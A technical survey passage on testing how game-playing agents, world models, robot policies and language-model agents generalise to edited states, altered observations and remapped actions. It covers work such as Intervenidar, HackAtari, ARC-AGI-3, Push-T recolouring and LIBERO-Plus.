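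In every state s, an agent that generalises well should meet two conditions:

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β

Here v̂(s) is the total reward the agent expects from s onwards, v_π(s) is what it collects on average, and v\*(s) is the most that any policy could collect. The thresholds δ and β are small, so the agent should predict its total reward accurately and collect nearly as much as possible. In off-policy and unreachable states, both conditions also have to hold for every possible first action.

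Testing in the training environment covers only on-policy states. Off-policy states may not test generalisation either, because agents explore while they train, and a tester without the training records can't tell which of these states the agent has already visited. After enough exploration, an agent that stores a separate value for every state, and so doesn't generalise at all, could pass in every reachable state. Unreachable states avoid this problem because the agent can't have visited them.

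An agent may need to handle situations that are impossible in its simulator, because they could occur in use. Witty and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trained on typical road surfaces and then comes to a newly paved road.

### Filling in one line in Amidar

In the Atari game Amidar, the player moves along a grid of lines and earns a reward the first time they cover each line segment. Touching one of the five enemies ends the episode. Witty and colleagues rebuilt the game as Intervenidar, in which a tester can edit the 88 line segments, the enemies and the player's position. The enemies follow a fixed timetable and every game starts the same way, so an agent could do well by learning one good route.

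The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate from the screen how much reward each action will lead to, and they were trained for about 50 million actions. An agent reached off-policy states by taking over partway through a game that a person or a different agent had been playing, or by making 10 or 20 random moves of its own. Unreachable states came from editing the game before it began.

In one case, filling in a single line segment at the start left the agent slightly closer to completing the level, but the agent collected only about a tenth of its usual reward.

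The agents generally did worse in unreachable states than in off-policy ones. Filling in segments and moving the player's starting position did the most harm. After these edits, the agent mostly stood still and often covered no segments before the episode ended. It also overestimated how much reward it would collect, although in the normal game its estimates were close and erred about equally in both directions.

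To check how much reward was available after each edit, Witty and colleagues trained new agents with the edit in place:

| Edit | Reward of an agent trained with the edit, compared with the original agent in the normal game |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player in a random position | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
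| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

For the first four edits, a high score was clearly possible, so difficulty can't explain a collapse in score. The 14% is odd because a game with fewer enemies should be safer. It probably reflects a training problem rather than a harder game, but it makes this edit hard to interpret.

Narrow experience explains part of the failure. Agents that began every training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward from the human starting points and after all five edits. Training for longer slightly reduced generalisation.

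Testers can also locate a fault more easily by editing one thing at a time than by starting the agent from a human player's position, which differs from the agent's usual positions in many ways. Tosch, Clary, Foley and Jensen released Toybox in 2019 to make such experiments easier. It is a set of rewritten Atari games, including Amidar and Breakout, that lets testers save, edit and reload the full game state.

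### Editing an Atari game's memory

Rewriting a game takes work, and the copy may differ from the original. Blüml and colleagues edit the original games instead. They have no access to the source code, so they change values in the console's memory while the game runs. They report that their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

Their LazyEnemy variation of Pong, which removes the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle, works as follows:

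1. Read the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed.
2. If the speed is positive, the ball is heading for the agent. Overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.
3. If it isn't, leave the memory alone.

Suppose the opponent's paddle is at height 90 and the console moves it to 92 to follow the ball. The edit resets it to 90 before the next frame, and keeps doing so while the ball is approaching the agent. The edit changes nothing else in memory.

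A single edit of this kind would change only the state. Repeating it in every frame changes a transition rule, in this case the one that moves the opponent. HackAtari contains both kinds of change, as well as changes to what the agent sees:

- In Space Invaders, the protective shields start one or three pixels further to the right.
- In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze has a different layout.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still.
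- In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, the blocks line up and stop moving.
- In other variations, objects change colour.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games with one to four variations each. (They give the total as 32 in one place and 30 in another.) The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Their scores were normalised as

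(agent's score − random player's score) / (expert human's score − random player's score)

so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human expert. Blüml and colleagues measured random play separately in each variation. Without this correction, a variation that gave away easy points would make an agent look better than it was.

Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the variations. The IMPALA agent still averaged above the human expert, but only because it had scored so far above the expert on the original games. In a closer comparison of 15 games, its performance fell by more than half on 10, and the other pixel-based agents lost even more.

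SCoBots, the legible agents in which Delfosse and colleagues had found the Pong shortcut, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Their drop was below 30% on 9 of the 15 games. These agents work from a list of objects and their properties, and choose actions with decision trees. All the object-based agents that Blüml and colleagues tested coped well with changes of colour, which hardly affect a list of positions, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to object-based agents in general.

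The overall figures combine changes to states, rules and appearance, so they don't isolate how agents cope with unfamiliar states. The shifted shields in Space Invaders test that more directly.

### Whether the altered games are harder

Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions of Atari games, so a drop in score could have come from the added difficulty. To rule this out, Blüml and colleagues mostly used simplifications, which they define as changes that leave people's scores the same or higher.

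They checked this with an online study of 15 games and one variation of each. They report 128 participants in their description of the method and 134 in their results. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played its variation for another 15 minutes.

People's scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also increases the reward for each robbery. They fell noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man with the new maze, though by much less than the agents' scores did. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned routes that suited only the old maze.

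The study supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder, but it doesn't show how much better people generalise. Everyone played the variation last, after the most practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes. The agents couldn't learn during the test, so the study compares people's adaptation with the agents' zero-shot performance. Blüml and colleagues also picked variations where most agents did badly and people were expected to do well, so the 15 games exaggerate the typical difference.

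A drop in score may also reflect the agent's goals rather than its knowledge. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching them. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in this game put fighting ahead of the rescue. In a variation without the monkeys and other dangers, an agent could understand the platforms and ladders perfectly and still score badly because it had learned to look for monkeys.

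### Setting one variable and running the simulation on

With an explicit world model, the tester can check predictions directly, without considering the agent's goals. The tester changes one state variable in the simulator, leaves the others as they were, and runs the simulation from there. The model starts from the same edited state, and the tester compares its prediction with the simulator's result. In 2026, researchers used this method to test CausalVAE, a network designed to learn how its latent variables affect one another.

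Running the simulation from the unedited state as well helps show what the edit changed. Suppose a red ball and a blue ball are rolling across a table, and the tester doubles the red ball's speed. In the simulator, the blue ball follows the same path as in the unedited run until the two collide. If the model predicts an immediate change in the blue ball's path, it has linked the motion of the two balls before they interact. If it predicts no change even after a collision, it has missed the red ball's effect on the blue one.

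### New instances of a game with hidden rules

Language-model agents can learn a game's rules from a few attempts, without any change to their weights. A tester can then give them a new instance of the game, with different characters or a different layout but the same rules, and see whether they apply what they learned.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games for this purpose. Many of the rules contradict common sense, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. The agent starts with only its goal and the available actions, and has to discover the rest by playing. In ten of the games, the instance changes between episodes.

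To find out how much the changes matter, Li and colleagues also ran these games with the same instance in every episode. They fitted a straight line to each agent's scores over ten episodes. The slope of the line, in points per episode on a normalised scale, measures how fast the agent improved:

| Model | Same instance every time | New instance every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
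| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Of the seven models, Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the instance stayed the same, gaining about 44 points between the first and tenth episodes. When the instance changed, it gained only about 20 points, and five of the other models improved faster. Much of what it learned from the repeated instance was therefore probably specific to that instance, such as which choices had worked.

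The records of play also support this. In a game about pleasing one's bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. In another game, where the player has to infer a king's tastes from the dishes he refuses, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu.

Small differences in the table mean little because there were only three trials per game. Qwen improved slightly faster, by 0.41, when the instance changed, although there is no obvious reason a changing game should be easier to learn. If that difference is due to chance, the drop of 0.59 for Opus 5 could be too. The drops of around 2 points or more for Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash are harder to attribute to chance. A slope also depends on where the agent starts, because an agent that does well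 in the first episode has less room to improve.

Li and colleagues compared the agents with college students, 21 to 30 of whom played each game. The students with the highest peak in each game had an average peak of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 in the same software that produced the table. But these students averaged only 53.5 across all their episodes, while Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0. The peak comparison also favours the students because it uses the best of more than twenty people in each game. The published transfer experiment leaves out Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two highest-scoring models in the main test, so these two may transfer what they learn better than the table suggests.

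### Levels that build on one another in ARC-AGI-3

In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, models play unfamiliar games without instructions, and every game includes new situations. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There is no text, and the player has to work out both the goal and the rules.

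Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial. In the public game ls20, a player pressing keys at random wins this level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and the designers avoid games that merely repeat one mechanism on a larger scale.

A later level may contain objects the agent hasn't met before, so it tests both how well the agent applies old rules in a new state and how well it learns new ones. If the agent gets stuck, the score alone doesn't show whether it learned the earlier rules badly or learned them well but failed to understand a new object.

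For each completed level, the agent scores (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical person needed and a is the number the agent used. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that takes fewer actions than a person gets a small bonus, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, the first contributes about 5% of the score and the last about 29%.

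The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public, whose results ARC Prize describes in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Around ten people tried each game for the first time, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35, while all 10 finished r11l.

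For each level, h is the median among the people who completed it. On a late level, this excludes everyone who had already given up, so an agent that scores 100% has matched the more successful players, not the average member of the public. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but switched to the median because a lucky early choice could set an unrealistic standard.

### Winning a level with the wrong rule

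In spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, ARC Prize examined 160 of their replays and reasoning traces. Other AI programs compared the reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

One common failure was winning a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. This was wrong, but the level could be won despite the mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus extended its mistaken theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

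The first level of ka59 had the same weakness as ordinary Pong, because a wrong rule was good enough to win. The second level exposed the error with a situation where the wrong and right rules led to different results.

A correct rule didn't always carry over either. In ar25, the player moves pieces and their mirror images. Opus understood the mirrored movement by its fourth step and won the first level. In the second level, it eventually discovered that the mirror line could move, but then also invented rules about punching holes.

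Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning under normal test conditions, so ARC Prize had to collect it in a separate mode.

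### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

These failures describe models from early 2026. Scores on the semi-private games, which developers can't see in advance, have since risen very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
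| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's setup | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores for GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes, while in the provider's setup it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests. The 37-point difference suggests that many of the failures in the standard setup came from losing information between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed the provider's setup to reach 100%. The change of setup explains only part of the rise since spring, because GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% without it.

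Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that it carried rules from one level to the next, because an agent that had to rediscover the controls on each level, or that won by trial and error, would have used far more actions. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

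Astra's notes contained compact, code-like descriptions of where the objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. As ARC Prize points out, the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, so the result still covers only that kind of environment.

### Checking learned rules on a new level

When an agent writes its rules as a program, a tester can learn something more precise than a score. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that has a language model write such a program. The program predicts what the screen will show next from the current situation and an action. The software tests each new version of the program against every move recorded so far. It also compares predictions with results as the agent plays, and cancels the rest of a plan at the first mismatch.

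On a new level, the first wrong prediction shows where the old rules stop working. In ls20, players can refuel at stations that each work only once. On the second level, an agent without the automatic stop assumed the stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to a used station and ran out of energy.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of each feature by removing it. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games in which people had needed the most actions:

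| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No automated planning | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Removing the automatic stop had the worst effect. Without it, 58% of actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed. Similarly, the models in AutumnBench often identified evidence against a rule but still used the rule.

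Fitting the rules to a new level can also make them less accurate on earlier ones. In ar25, an agent without the check against past moves revised its program to identify which piece was active. The new version predicted the current level better, but its accuracy on all recorded moves fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Testing only on the current level would have missed this drop. With the check in place, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the recorded moves.

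With the full system, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on all 25 public games, compared with 58.7% in an ordinary coding tool. As with Rodionov's result, the public games may have been in the model's training data, but any advantage from that would apply to both setups.

Even when the program appeared correct, the score depended on how the agent used it. When the agent without automated planning reached the fifth level of ls20, its program had passed all 252 checks against past moves. The agent worked out its routes by hand and needed 233 actions to finish the level, while the full system needed 65.

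## Changing what the agent observes

A tester can change the observation function and leave the transition function alone, so that the environment looks different to the agent but works the same way. This is like having a cook who has always worked under white light make a stew under red light. The stew cooks the same way, so if the cook burns it, they probably misjudged how it looked, and the mistake is no reason to doubt their understanding of heat.

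Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, describe such an environment with two equations:

- next state = f(state, action, noise)
- observation = g(state, c)

Here the context c is anything that affects the picture but not the physics, such as the colour of a table. Because f does not depend on c, whatever the agent correctly learned about f still holds after the change. A drop in score therefore suggests a problem with how the agent works out the state from the picture.

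In a latent world model, the predictor learns the rules in terms of the codes that the encoder produces, so an unfamiliar table colour can give it a code it has never received. The model then predicts badly because its knowledge of the rules works only for a familiar appearance. A tester can check for this problem by drawing the same state in two ways and comparing the codes. In one of Resani and Shi's tests, changing a pattern in the image border moved the codes about three times as far as one step of real movement did. The codes still contained the physical state, since a simple readout could recover the block's position to within about 5 pixels.

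### Five ways to change the view

- **Recolouring** usually keeps all the information about the state. The agent has to recognise the same objects in new colours.
- **Distractors** are additions that don't affect the task, such as extra objects on a table. The agent has to ignore them.
- **Occlusion** removes information. The agent has to work out what is hidden from earlier observations and the rules, so this change does test knowledge of the rules, as AutumnBench's masked frames do.
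- **A changed viewpoint** alters how the picture relates to the agent's actions. If the camera moves to the opposite side of the table, a cup on the left of the picture now calls for the opposite movement. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives this as a reason why robots find new viewpoints hard.
- **Reversing a correlation** changes which appearances go with which outcomes. For example, if the pans with red handles have always been the hot ones, the tester now heats the pans with blue handles. Every picture may look familiar.

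One change can have several of these effects. Painting the table the same colour as a block hides the block, and so does moving the camera behind a taller object. Maes and colleagues tested distractors by placing solid squares at random positions on the image. A few squares had little effect on their models' performance, but it fell rapidly as the number grew. Some squares may have covered the block, so the drop may reflect occlusion as well as distraction. Keeping the squares away from the block would separate these effects.

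Maes and colleagues' platform, stable-worldmodel, can change the image an agent receives either by editing a property of the simulator or by rewriting each finished frame before the agent receives it. Rewriting frames cannot affect the transition function, and it works even for Atari games whose code a tester cannot edit.

### Recolouring Push-T

Maes and colleagues tested three latent world models on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block across a white canvas. LeWM and PLDM learn their encoder and predictor together. DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder that had already learned from a large collection of general images. The table shows how often each model's plans succeeded:

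| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the target marker | 14.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the canvas | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The scores in the first row are surprisingly low, given that LeWM scored 94% and DINO-WM 92% on the unaltered task in the paper's main comparison. According to the appendices, each attempt takes its start and goal from points 25 steps apart in one recorded trajectory. In the main comparison, an expert produced both these trajectories and the training data. In the colour experiment, the trajectories came from an agent acting at random, so the models faced unfamiliar situations even when nothing was changed, which explains the lower scores. Changing the canvas colour then lowered LeWM's score from 50.8%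 to 6.0%. The experiment didn't measure how much the new colour would lower scores from familiar starting positions.

DINO-WM seems much more robust, but its success rate could not fall far because it started at only 20%. The percentages for the altered versions are all multiples of 2, which suggests 50 attempts each. If so, the drop from 20% to 18% is one attempt, and the drop to 10% is five. Repeating the test with expert trajectories, where DINO-WM starts at 92%, would show whether its pretrained encoder makes it more robust.

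Besides colour changes, LeWM also handled changes to the agent's velocity and angle poorly, with success falling to 16.0% and 14.0% respectively. The models had little chance to correct mistakes because they followed each plan for 25 steps before getting a new observation, and each attempt ended after 50 steps.

In a more detailed test, Maes and colleagues gave LeWM canvases of many colours. It did well on green and on colours close to white, but its success rate fell sharply on strong reds, blues and purples. They suggest that green was easier because the target marker is green, so LeWM had seen that colour throughout training. A green canvas makes the marker harder to see, but LeWM may not need the marker, since it receives its goal as a picture of the finished scene.

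### Prediction error and planning success

Maes and colleagues found that a model's prediction error on a trajectory was a poor guide to whether its plan had worked. They tested LeWM and PLDM on 256 trajectories in each of four settings: the expert's training trajectories, new expert trajectories, random trajectories, and random trajectories with every property of the scene varied. Average error rose from each setting to the next. Within each setting, though, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both models.

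Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures, rather than the size of the error. The overlap doesn't quite establish this. An unfamiliar input could cause a small error in the differences between actions, and Min and colleagues found that such an error can matter more to a planner than a larger error common to all actions.

Even reducing the error in those differences doesn't guarantee better plans. Resani and Shi trained LeWM further on 10,000 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair started from the same saved state, with a real action in one and no action in the other. One version learned to match the difference between the two runs, and a control learned from the same runs without comparing them. The first version's error in predicting the effects of actions was 29% lower than the control's. But planning success fell from 94% to 54% for the first version and 58%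 for the control. Resani and Shi attribute the drop to the predictor, because success was still only 36% when they kept the encoder fixed. Testing whether a model can plan in a recoloured environment therefore requires measuring its planning success there.

### Reversing a correlation

A model can fail on a new canvas colour just because it has never seen that colour, so reversing a correlation is a more specific test of whether the model relies on a surface regularity. Resani and Shi call the misleading variable a nuisance.

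One of Resani and Shi's tests uses an artificial system with four objects and three nuisance variables. An action pushes one object, and the effect spreads to the others. The action never affects the nuisance variables, but in training a hidden common cause correlates them with the action at 0.95. The test reverses this correlation. One model had to choose a single variable where the action enters the system, and it chose a nuisance variable in every test case. With extra training on which variable responds first to an action, it chose the right object in 99.95% of cases, although they also changed another setting in that version.

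Resani and Shi ran a similar test on Push-T, giving the model the numerical positions of the agent and the block instead of pictures. The nuisances now varied with how the agent would make contact with the block. They also added noise to the position readings. A model with exact positions would gain little from the nuisances, but with noisy positions, the nuisances help fill in the missing information. When the correlation reversed, prediction error rose to 2.9 times its usual level.

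Training on pairs of examples that differed only in the nuisances, with a penalty for predicting different physical outcomes within a pair, cut the model's error under reversal by 44% and 55% in two runs. It raised the ordinary error by only about 4%. The same method was less successful on images, where a general penalty on differences between codes made the predictions less accurate.

Resani and Shi then combined reversed correlations with changed physics, using the block-pushing task from CausalWorld. A visual pattern in the training images went with how the block responded to the robot's action. They used three tests:

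| | Correlation between pattern and response | Block mass and friction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | about +0.9 | Original |
| Visual test | about −0.9 | Original |
| Mechanism test | 0 | Changed, with a heavier block |
| Combined test | about −0.9 | Changed, with a heavier block |

The mechanism test changes the physics and also removes the correlation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of physics. A tester could change only the physics by keeping the correlation at +0.9 and making the block heavier. The visual and combined tests differ only in physics, so comparing their results isolates the effect of that change.

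As before, one model learned from the differences between paired runs, and a control learned from the same runs separately. When the action moved the block, the first model's error in predicting the effect was 3.9% lower than the control's in the visual test, 20.3% lower in the mechanism test and 19.5% lower in the combined test. The method therefore helped mainly when the physics changed. In all three tests, it also made predicted effects about 66% less sensitive to the visual pattern, when measured in the model's own codes. However, the first model's error in predicting where the block would end up was more than 50% higher than the control's. This increase disappeared when Resani and Shi applied the method to a model they had already trained. All these figures compare two ways of training, so they don't show which test was hardest.

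The first version of the tests introduced a misleading pattern of its own. Resani and Shi had collected two separate sets of examples, one where the block moved and one where it stayed still, and the starting positions differed between them. A program that knew only how each example began could usually tell the sets apart, scoring 0.834, where guessing scores 0.5. Resani and Shi discarded those results and rebuilt the tests so that the same program did no better than guessing.

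### Robot arms with altered cameras, lighting and backgrounds

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in seven ways. Most of the agents it tested are vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. *DIVA* (2026) describes the standard zero-shot procedure, in which a model trains only on the unaltered tasks and then attempts each of 10,030 altered versions once.

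Four of the seven changes affect only the images. The other three move the objects, change the arm's starting pose and reword the instruction. The table gives success rates for the four visual changes. The figures for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026). Those for 4D-WAM come from *Change WAM* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which adds a module called ChangeWAM to 4D-WAM.

| Model | Camera moved | New background | New lighting | Image noise |
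|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 93.3% | 88.7% | 75.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 10.4% | 93.6% | 76.8% | 49.9% |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| 4D-WAM with ChangeWAM | 60.9% | 91.9% | 98.8% | 72.8% |

Every model in the table performed worst when the camera was moved. *ΔWAM*, another robot model from 2026, similarly succeeded 60.9% of the time with a moved camera and 94.1% with a new background. Overall drops need not be large, though, since the best model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison succeeded in 93.9% of all the altered versions.

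*RoboSeed* warns against treating the differences between columns as causal, because the changes are not equally difficult. Fei and colleagues moved the camera by up to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away, and there is no common scale for comparing these moves with a new table texture.

Some models, such as OpenVLA-OFT, also have a second camera on the robot's wrist, which stays in place when the main camera is moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera completely, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. Much of the apparent robustness to new lighting and viewpoints may therefore come from the wrist camera, whose view changed very little.

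A model can also pass an appearance test by ignoring what it sees. For example, a robot that always reached for the same spot would be unaffected by any change of colour. Adding distractor objects barely affected the performance of five of the models, but moving the target object made it much worse. Fei and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised where the target usually was.

The same problem appeared with language. Rewording the instruction did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance, but on one group of tasks, deleting it did little harm either. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the model tended to carry out the original task. A tester should therefore pair each change that the agent ought to ignore with one that ought to alter its behaviour.

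Training on varied scenes helps a great deal. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same software generated the training and test scenes, so the higher score doesn't show whether a model trained on one viewpoint can cope with new ones.

### Predicting robustness from the encoder

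If appearance changes mainly test how an agent reads the scene, the network that processes the images should matter a great deal. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, examined nine image and video networks before anyone had trained them to control a robot. They gave each network pairs of pictures that showed the same simulator state with a different appearance, and calculated

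q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here d is the shift in the network's code when the scene's appearance changes, and Pd is the part of that shift along directions in which the codes of 40 ordinary scenes differ. If q is 0, the network may encode the altered scene as it would a different ordinary scene. If q is 1, the shift is in a direction in which the codes of those scenes do not differ, so a robot controller could learn to ignore it without confusing one scene with another.

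Networks with a higher q before robot training were more robust after it. For Wan2.2, a video generator, q averaged 0.594, and the robot succeeded in 46.5% of the visually altered tasks. For FLUX.2, an image editor, the figures were 0.799 and 89.0%. Across all nine networks, the correlation between average q and average success rate is about 0.91. The networks also differ in design and training, so this doesn't prove that a higher q causes the robustness. A closer comparison is with a copy of FLUX.2 that started robot training without having learned from other images. It succeeded in only 63.9% of the tasks.

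### When a change of appearance is unfair

Changing a colour is a fair test of robustness only if the colour doesn't affect the rules or the goal. In the maze of Suau and colleagues, a green or purple signal indicates which goal the agent should enter, so recolouring the signal changes the correct goal. In one of LongChang's scenes, red and blue balls jump on every third contact. Recolouring a ball there may change which rule applies to it, so colour is part of the state. A tester can check whether any rule or goal in the program refers to the colour.

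Colour can carry information even when it isn't part of the environment's rules. A burner glows red when it is hot, so a cook is right to judge its temperature by the glow. Under a red bulb, every burner may look hot. The test is still fair if the cook can tell which burners are on from the dial or steam. Without those clues, even a cook who understood the kitchen perfectly would have to guess.

Moving the camera raises the same problem. The right movement for a given image can depend on the camera's position, so the robot has to work out where the camera is. It can do this if its own arm or the edges of the table are in view, or if it can make a small movement and watch the result. If it has only a close-up of one object, it may not be able to tell, and the test would then violate Irpan and Song's principle because no single policy would be right for both camera positions.

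Push-T's canvas passes these checks as long as the block and the agent remain visible. But LeWM was trained only on a white canvas, so its training didn't show that the colour could vary or that it didn't matter. The failure matters to someone deciding whether to use a robot in a different kitchen, whatever the reason for it. A tester could find out whether a model can learn that colour is irrelevant by varying the canvas colour during training and testing on colours that were left out.

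## Changing the actions

A tester can also change the agent's controls or interfere with their use. For example, someone could rewire a cook's stove so that each knob works a different burner, lock a knob, or turn one back while the cook is chopping. The food would still respond to heat as before. A fourth kind of test leaves the controls alone and compares two actions taken from the same state.

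| Change | In the kitchen | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remap a control | The left knob now works the right burner | Whether the agent stores the effects of its actions separately from the rest of the dynamics |
| Remove or add an action | The knob is locked | Whether the agent can reach the same result another way |
| Override a choice | Someone turns the knob back | Whether the agent knows where it is once it is off its usual route |
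| Pair two actions | Compare turning the knob up with turning it down | Whether the model's prediction depends on the action at all |

### Remapping the controls

In a remapped environment, the agent has the same buttons but they do different things. If σ(a) is the old action that button a now performs, the new transition function is

T′(s, a) = T(s, σ(a))

Remapping the keys changes which key makes each move, but the same moves remain possible in every state. On a grid of 100 cells with four arrow keys, an agent that stores the result of every key in every cell has to relearn 400 facts, while one that stores the layout separately from the keys has to relearn only four, one for each key.

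*Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients* (2020) compared two simple agents of roughly these kinds. One stored a value for each action in each state. The other stored a value for moving from one state to the next, and learned separately which action produces that move. When the action labels were shuffled after training, the second agent learned the new environment much faster, because its values were still correct. But the first agent also learned quickly, probably because starting with its old values was better than starting with none. Fast recovery alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent stores its controls separately.

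A remapping test is only fair if the agent can try the new controls first. *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (2022) points out that an agent's first action after a shuffle is effectively random. With two opposite controls, one press shows what both do, but larger sets take longer. A tester could let the agent press each key once in a corner of the grid and then score it elsewhere, where an agent that had to relearn every cell would fail.

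In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) tested Algorithm Distillation, a transformer that improves at a new task by reading the history of its own attempts. Each of its outputs stands for one fixed action, and its success rate in a grid world fell when they shuffled the actions. Training it on shuffled actions did not help. They built another version that receives new random codes for the actions at every training step, so it has to learn what each action does from the history. This version coped with shuffled actions and with a set of 125 actions, 75 of which it had never used.

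Language-model agents can read descriptions of actions, so a tester can rename the actions and explain what each one does. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method in 16 environments. It replaced the action names, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols, but kept the effects and written descriptions the same. The table gives scores for WebShop, a simulated online shop. The AgentLM models had trained on recorded runs from the same set of environments with the original names, but the GPT models had not.

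| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

The results for synonyms are clearer evidence than those for symbols, because GPT-5 mini's performance also collapsed when the names were symbols, which suggests that version may simply be harder. Case studies showed trained agents repeatedly calling actions by their old names, so at least part of the failure came from habit. An agent that does this may still understand how the shop works.

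Renaming the actions lowered scores more in some environments than in others. AgentLM-14b scored 38% on database tasks regardless of the action names. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, training on recorded runs raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names. With synonyms, the trained version scored 44 and the untrained one 49, so training no longer helped.

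### Removing and adding actions

When a tester removes an action, the others still work as before, so a correct model of the base environment remains correct. A zero-shot test is therefore fair if the agent knows which action was removed. For example, a cook who finds the stove knob locked can still lift the pot off the burner. AutumnBench's planning tests remove the reset action.

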